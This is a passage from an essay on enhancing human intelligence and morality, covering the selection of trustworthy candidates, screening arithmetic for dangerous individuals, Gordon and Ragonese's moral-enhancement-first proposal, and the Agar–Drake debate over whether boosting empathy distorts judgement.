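A 2026 post, *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, combines brain implants with careful selection. Its author thinks people could control changes in their own values better than AI companies can control changes in an AI's, because people can observe their own thoughts and feelings. Someone who was very good at such introspection and understood how the brain produces motives might notice a value slipping and correct it. An implant that improved introspection along with intelligence should therefore make a person's values more stable.

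The post distinguishes two kinds of mental trap. Some disable the person who falls into them, so that person is unlikely to take over the world. For example, a patient with an electrode in her thalamus kept pressing the button that activated it because it gave her erotic pleasure, and she neglected her obligations. Other changes, such as caring less about outsiders, leave a person's abilities intact and so are more dangerous to everyone else.

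The author does not yet know how to design an implant that greatly improves thinking while preserving introspection. There is also little evidence that more intelligent people are better at seeing their own faults. And keeping a person's values stable is good only if the values are good. A more introspective Stalin, for example, might notice when he first began to feel mercy and suppress it.

The author therefore proposes choosing people who have spent many years in careers that help others, are good at introspection and are well regarded by close friends and relatives. Testers could also look for involuntary signs of empathy, such as tiny facial movements. Surgeons would enhance several people together, so that no one became a lone superintelligence shaped by private quirks or isolation. Enhancing people together could help, but it would also create the kind of close group that worries Benson-Tilsen.

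One commenter thought the list left out the most important sign, a record of keeping promises when doing so meant a sacrifice and the person expected no reward. The commenter worried that kindness alone might turn into some form of utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible. A sufficiently powerful utilitarian might decide that the matter in existing people's bodies could support many happier beings. Keeping a promise to look after existing humans would rule this out.

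The author replied that a kind person would probably not kill people to make room for others, because killing them is unkind. That seems right about kindness as most people understand it. But strong enhancement might change how someone understands kindness, and a kind mind could also harm people less directly, for example by giving most of the world's resources to new beings who would enjoy them more.

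Promises are imperfect evidence too, since a clever person can find a loophole and some people keep difficult promises to gangs or dictators. Still, a record of keeping difficult promises is harder to fake than a good interview and better evidence of how someone would treat people who could no longer punish him. The commenter compared the problem to staying committed to a spouse while both people change, but noted that an enhanced person would be growing alone. That person would have to keep caring about people who could no longer be his intellectual partners.

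The author admitted having no principled way to select for this kind of commitment, and could name only one suitable person, Yudkowsky.

Even good tests would protect a small team much better than a large population. Suppose 1% of candidates are dangerous, and that a test rejects 90% of them along with 5% of everyone else. About one in 940 of those who pass would then be dangerous. The table shows the chance that a group contains at least one dangerous person:

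| Group | No test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 people | Almost 100% | 65% |

A 90% success rate for screening may be optimistic when applied to patient manipulators, who are good at making a favourable impression. Benson-Tilsen also thinks limiting enhancement to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He assumes it would be open to everyone, so screening could at most decide who joined a particular project.

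### Moral enhancement as an entry requirement

Another possibility is to improve people's characters before raising their intelligence. Gordon and Ragonese propose doing this in two stages:

1. Only researchers who are trying to develop safe moral enhancement would receive advanced cognitive enhancement. Psychologists would screen them for deeply dangerous traits, but not for ordinary moral flaws.
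2. Once safe and effective moral enhancement existed, anyone could have it. Cognitive enhancement would also become available, but only to people who had first volunteered for moral enhancement.

Gordon and Ragonese try to reduce the danger that Persson and Savulescu fear from a wicked minority without giving up the benefits of research. They accept that a dangerous researcher might pass the screening or that the technology might leak, but they think these risks are smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement.

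A rule that people must accept moral enhancement to have their intelligence enhanced would work well against a Stalin who had no alternative. He would probably refuse moral enhancement, such as the kindness pill, and stay as intelligent as he is. If he accepted it and it worked, he would become less dangerous. But every country and clinic would have to enforce the rule, because people who wanted only greater intelligence would go to the first one that dropped it.

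The proposal also fits drugs and implants better than genetic methods. Gordon and Ragonese insist that moral enhancement be voluntary because they think compulsory treatment would violate people's control over their own bodies. An embryo cannot volunteer, so parents would have to make both decisions for the child.

In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, Sparrow raises the political objection that treating everyone as equals would be harder to defend if people could reliably identify some of their fellow citizens as biologically more moral. Enhanced people might, for example, claim to deserve more influence over the government. Gordon and Ragonese reply that open access to enhancement would reduce this danger, but admit it would not remove it.

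A more basic problem is that moral enhancement might make people's judgement worse. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* that this is "almost inevitable" if scientists try to improve moral motivation significantly by biomedical means. Good judgement depends on a balance between abilities such as empathy for strangers, love for one's family, moral reasoning and the will to act. A drug would probably strengthen some of these and not others. In *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* (2014), Agar adds that moral enhancement would probably make threats of extinction worse.

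In one of Agar's examples, a mother steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it to buy her child a better education. Her love for her child is too strong compared with her concern for strangers. Agar also imagines people who become terrorists because they are exceptionally good at following moral arguments and acting on the conclusions. He accepts that giving a psychopath a normal amount of empathy could be an improvement, but thinks too much of a moral ability is as bad as too little.

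Drake (2016) answers in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?* that having more empathy than normal need not mean having too much. People vary continuously in empathy, and women have more of it than men on average without having worse moral judgement. The extraordinary empathy of Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, seems to have helped him treat both victims and perpetrators of apartheid with compassion.

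Drake also doubts that normal judgement has the right balance. He imagines a parent who spends an extra $40,000 to send a child to a slightly better university. The same money could have vaccinated about 2,815 children against serious diseases, at $14.21 each. Most people would think the parent did nothing wrong, although the choice probably does far more harm than stealing one dialysis machine.

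Drake is probably right about modest changes. Someone who became as compassionate as the kindest tenth of people would most likely behave better. But his examples, such as Tutu, fall within the range of people alive today, and strong enhancement would go beyond it. A designer who wanted to match unprecedented intelligence with unprecedented empathy would have no person to use as a model.

Agar's warning also applies to cognitive enhancement on its own. Moral reasoning is one of the abilities he wants to keep in balance, and a large gain in intelligence would probably strengthen it without strengthening empathy. His terrorists already reason well, so making them cleverer could leave them even less balanced.
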